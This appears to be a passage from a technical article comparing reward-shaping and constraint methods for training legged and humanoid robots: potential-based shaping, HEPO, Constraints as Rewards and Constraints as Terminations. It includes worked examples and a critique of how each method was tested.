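All three versions reached similar scores. The potential-based version learned slightly faster, finished slightly higher, and varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95 compared with 1.9 for the usual version and 2.0 for the baseline. Without the helper terms, the robot ran with its legs turned inward and often ended the episode early in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected both problems.

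The two versions differed most clearly when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one helper term at a time, from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. This hardly affected the potential-based version. In the usual version, a high weight made the robot pursue the helper term even when that lowered the baseline reward. The uprightness term was especially harmful, because a running robot has to lean into turns and its torso naturally sways.

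This experiment doesn't quite test the theorem. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting inside the shaping formula made training unstable, so they set γ to 1 there but kept 0.99 for PPO's return. With γ = 0.99 in both places, a robot holding a perfect posture, with a potential of 1, loses 0.01 points at every step, which is a confusing signal. Setting γ to 1 in the shaping formula removes this loss but, as they acknowledge, gives up the theorem's guarantee.

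A short calculation shows how much of the guarantee is lost. If the return uses γ but the shaping formula does not, the shaping adds up to

Σ γᵏ [Φ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)] = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ Φ(sₖ₊₁)

The last part is an ordinary reward for the level of the helper term, at 1% of that term's weight. The potential-based uprightness term had a weight of 1, so it had the same lasting effect on the return as an ordinary term with a weight of 0.01. The usual version had a weight of 5. Even with the potential-based term at ten times its tuned weight and the usual term at a tenth of its own, the potential-based term rewarded a lasting upright posture less, with an equivalent weight of 0.1 compared with 0.5.

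This probably explains part of the robustness. The robots' average heights also fit this explanation. They were 0.596 metres in the usual version, almost exactly the target, and 0.639 metres in the potential-based one. A fairer test would include ordinary helper terms with very small weights. But those terms would give a much weaker signal early in training, so the potential-based version may still have an advantage.

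### Training a second policy as a minimum standard

Lee, Hong and Agrawal's method, called HEPO (Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization), doesn't try to preserve the best policy. It requires the robot to do at least as well on the task as it would have done by following the helper reward alone. If J is the return from the task reward and H the return from the helper reward, the problem is to

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

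Here π is the main policy and π_H is a second policy that trains only on the helper reward. In each round, each policy controls half of the simulated episodes. Both then learn from all of the data, with a correction for how likely each policy was to choose the recorded actions, so HEPO needs no more simulation than ordinary PPO. The main policy trains on this reward at each step:

(1 + α)r + h

where r is the task reward, h is the helper reward and α is a multiplier that starts at zero. After each round, the algorithm estimates which policy does better on the task. If the main policy is behind, α rises and the task reward counts for more. If it is ahead, α falls, though never below zero. Lee and colleagues found that α tended to change too violently, so they smoothed it by using the median of the last eight estimates.

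For example, suppose the main policy stands still, which earns 100 helper points and no task points, while its clumsy attempts at walking earn 60 helper points and 30 task points. When α is zero, standing has the higher total, 100 to 90. If the second policy has learned a gait that earns 10 task points, the main policy is earning fewer task points than the second, so α rises. Once α passes one third, the extra weight on task points gives the attempts at walking a higher total than standing.

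If the second policy also stands still, the main policy already matches it and α stays at zero. HEPO therefore offers little protection when the helper reward causes both policies to fail in the same way. That shared failure is less likely for the Isaac Gym humanoid, because its helper reward is the benchmark's full reward, which already includes progress towards the target. The main policy in effect receives the progress term twice, plus any extra weight from α.

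With perfect training, the constraint would be unnecessary. A policy that maximises J + H scores at least as high on that sum as π_H does. Since π_H already has the highest possible H, the policy must do at least as well as π_H on J. The constraint can matter only because training is imperfect, so experiments matter more than the formula.

### Twenty-nine tasks and twelve student rewards

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on nine Isaac Gym tasks and 20 tasks for a pair of simulated hands, running each method five times per task. On average, a HEPO run had a 62% chance of doing better on the task than a run that used the helper reward alone. The confidence interval lay entirely above 50%, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. The 62% figure does not measure how much better the HEPO runs did.

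Training on the task reward alone generally did worse than using the helper reward, and potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone. Adding the two rewards with equal weight did slightly worse than the helper reward alone. In further tests on three tasks, HEPO worked across a wide range of weights, while the plain sum was sensitive to them. When Lee and colleagues trained the second policy on the task reward instead, as an earlier method did, performance dropped, sometimes below that of the helper reward alone.

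Experts had extensively tuned the benchmark's helper rewards, so Lee and colleagues also asked twelve graduate students to write their own for a simulated arm that opens a cabinet drawer. Half of the students revised their rewards by training with HEPO, and the other half by training with PPO. Lee and colleagues then trained policies with both methods on all twelve final rewards. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the score of PPO with the benchmark's own reward.

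| Training method | Task score | 95% confidence interval | Chance of beating the helper reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEPO | 0.94 | 0.85 to 1.03 | 73% |
| Helper reward alone | 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.52 | 50% |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 22% |

With HEPO, the students' rewards worked nearly as well as the experts' reward did with PPO. For nine of the twelve rewards, HEPO was clearly better than using the helper reward alone. Some of the rewards had badly chosen weights, and two had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. Helper rewards that worked better on their own also worked better with HEPO, with a correlation of 0.9, so their quality still mattered.

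The scores are averages of the middle half of the runs, so a score of 0.00 for potential-based shaping doesn't mean every run failed. The shaping results are better explained by training not finding the best policy, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. The task reward was 1 for an open drawer and 0 otherwise, so the arm had to open the drawer through exploration before that reward could guide it. Lee and colleagues instead take the results as evidence that the theorem's guarantee "rarely holds in practice".

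Lee and colleagues also chose a poor potential. They used the helper reward itself, although Ng and colleagues recommend a potential that approximates the future return. The original theorem requires the potential to depend only on the situation, but the benchmark's helper reward for this task includes a penalty on the size of the action. Lee and colleagues also kept the discount factor in the formula, which Jeon and colleagues had found harmful. The result is therefore good evidence against this quick way of turning a reward into a potential, especially when success is rare.

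The student study is encouraging but indirect evidence for balancing robots, because it covers one arm and one task, in which success is easy to define. Only one of the 29 benchmark tasks involves a humanoid, and its task reward measures progress towards a target. Training for balance would need a task reward that measures balance, such as how long the robot stays on its feet after a push. If that reward counted a robot braced on its hands as standing, HEPO would reinforce the mistake, because α can only add weight to the task reward. Lee and colleagues also note that they can't guarantee HEPO converges to the best policy.

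### Limits in place of penalty terms

A designer can also replace some of the helper terms in the reward sum with limits. For example, the reward could measure only walking speed, while the torso must stay within 20 degrees of vertical and the head above 1.1 metres. Straightening the torso from 15 degrees to vertical then earns no reward, and a kneeling robot breaks the height limit even if its torso is upright. A robot can meet both limits by standing still, so it still needs the speed reward to learn to walk.

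Limits are easier to choose than weights because they have physical units. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) credits earlier studies of legged robots with showing that using limits makes controllers easier to understand and tune. It also reports that those studies' methods needed a separate value estimate for each limit and became less stable as designers added more limits.

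In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) took the idea furthest by using no reward at all. They trained Sony's Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs with wheels, to stand up from a random pose. They wrote each requirement as a function whose expected discounted total had to be at least zero. At the end of the episode, each leg had to be within 0.001 radians and 1 millimetre of its target, and the body had to be level. The robot also had to avoid falling, touching the floor with its body or swinging a hip faster than 2 radians per second.

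The policy trains on the weighted sum

λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₘgₘ

This has the same form as a composite reward, except that the algorithm sets the weights. Each weight λ starts at zero, increases while the robot violates the corresponding requirement, and decreases once the robot meets it with a margin. With an ordinary reward, a robot can keep falling if a better pose offsets the penalty, but here the penalty grows until a better pose can no longer offset it. The rules against falling, floor contact and fast swings allow no violations, so their functions are never above zero and their weights can't decrease.

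In simulation, the robot reached the target pose, and the same policy then worked on the physical robot without further training. Policies trained on five hand-written rewards did not reach the pose. This comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the five rewards contained only a penalty for falling and a term for the positions and speeds of the leg joints. They left out floor contact and the body's tilt. Ishihara and colleagues say they are not claiming that every possible reward function would fail at the task. Their method would also fail if the specification were impossible to meet. If they had required Bora's unbalanced one-leg pose, the robot could never have satisfied both the pose and the rule against falling, and those weights would have kept rising.

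### Ending the episode when the robot breaks a limit

Constraints as Terminations (CaT) enforces limits without separate multipliers. When the robot breaks a limit, the simulator ends the episode with some probability, so the robot risks losing its future reward. CaT works with ordinary PPO, and more limits add almost no overhead. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) used it to train Bolt, a two-legged robot with point feet, in simulation before transferring the policy directly to the real robot. When Bolt stands on one foot, its support area is almost zero, so it can't balance by shifting pressure within the foot.

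Under CaT, the reward a robot loses on average by breaking a limit depends on how much it could still earn. Suppose breaking a limit carries a 5% chance of termination. A robot on course to earn another 100 points loses 5 on average, and one on course to earn 1,000 loses 50. The average loss therefore grows as the robot improves, whereas a fixed penalty stays the same. But the robot with 1,000 points left to earn will still come out ahead if breaking the limit gains it more than 50 points.

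The method also needs future rewards to be positive. If the robot expects negative rewards, it earns more by ending the episode early, as the heavily penalised robots did by falling. The Bolt study avoids this by defining its reward as non-negative. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* notes that earlier work with CaT had not examined how terminations interact with reward design.

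CaT does not penalize the robot until it breaks a limit. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) therefore starts its penalty at a set fraction of the limit and increases it smoothly as the robot gets closer, up to a maximum. This encourages the policy to slow a jerky movement before it exceeds the limit. Because the penalty has a maximum, a large enough reward gain elsewhere could still outweigh it.

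*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps the penalty terms for limits but adapts their weights during training. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) handles the limits in a separate optimisation step, so engineers can use different settings in training and on the finished robot.

All of these methods require the designer to think of the right limit. Bora's robot held its waist at 45 degrees, the end of the joint's range, so a rule that kept every joint within its range would have allowed the twist.
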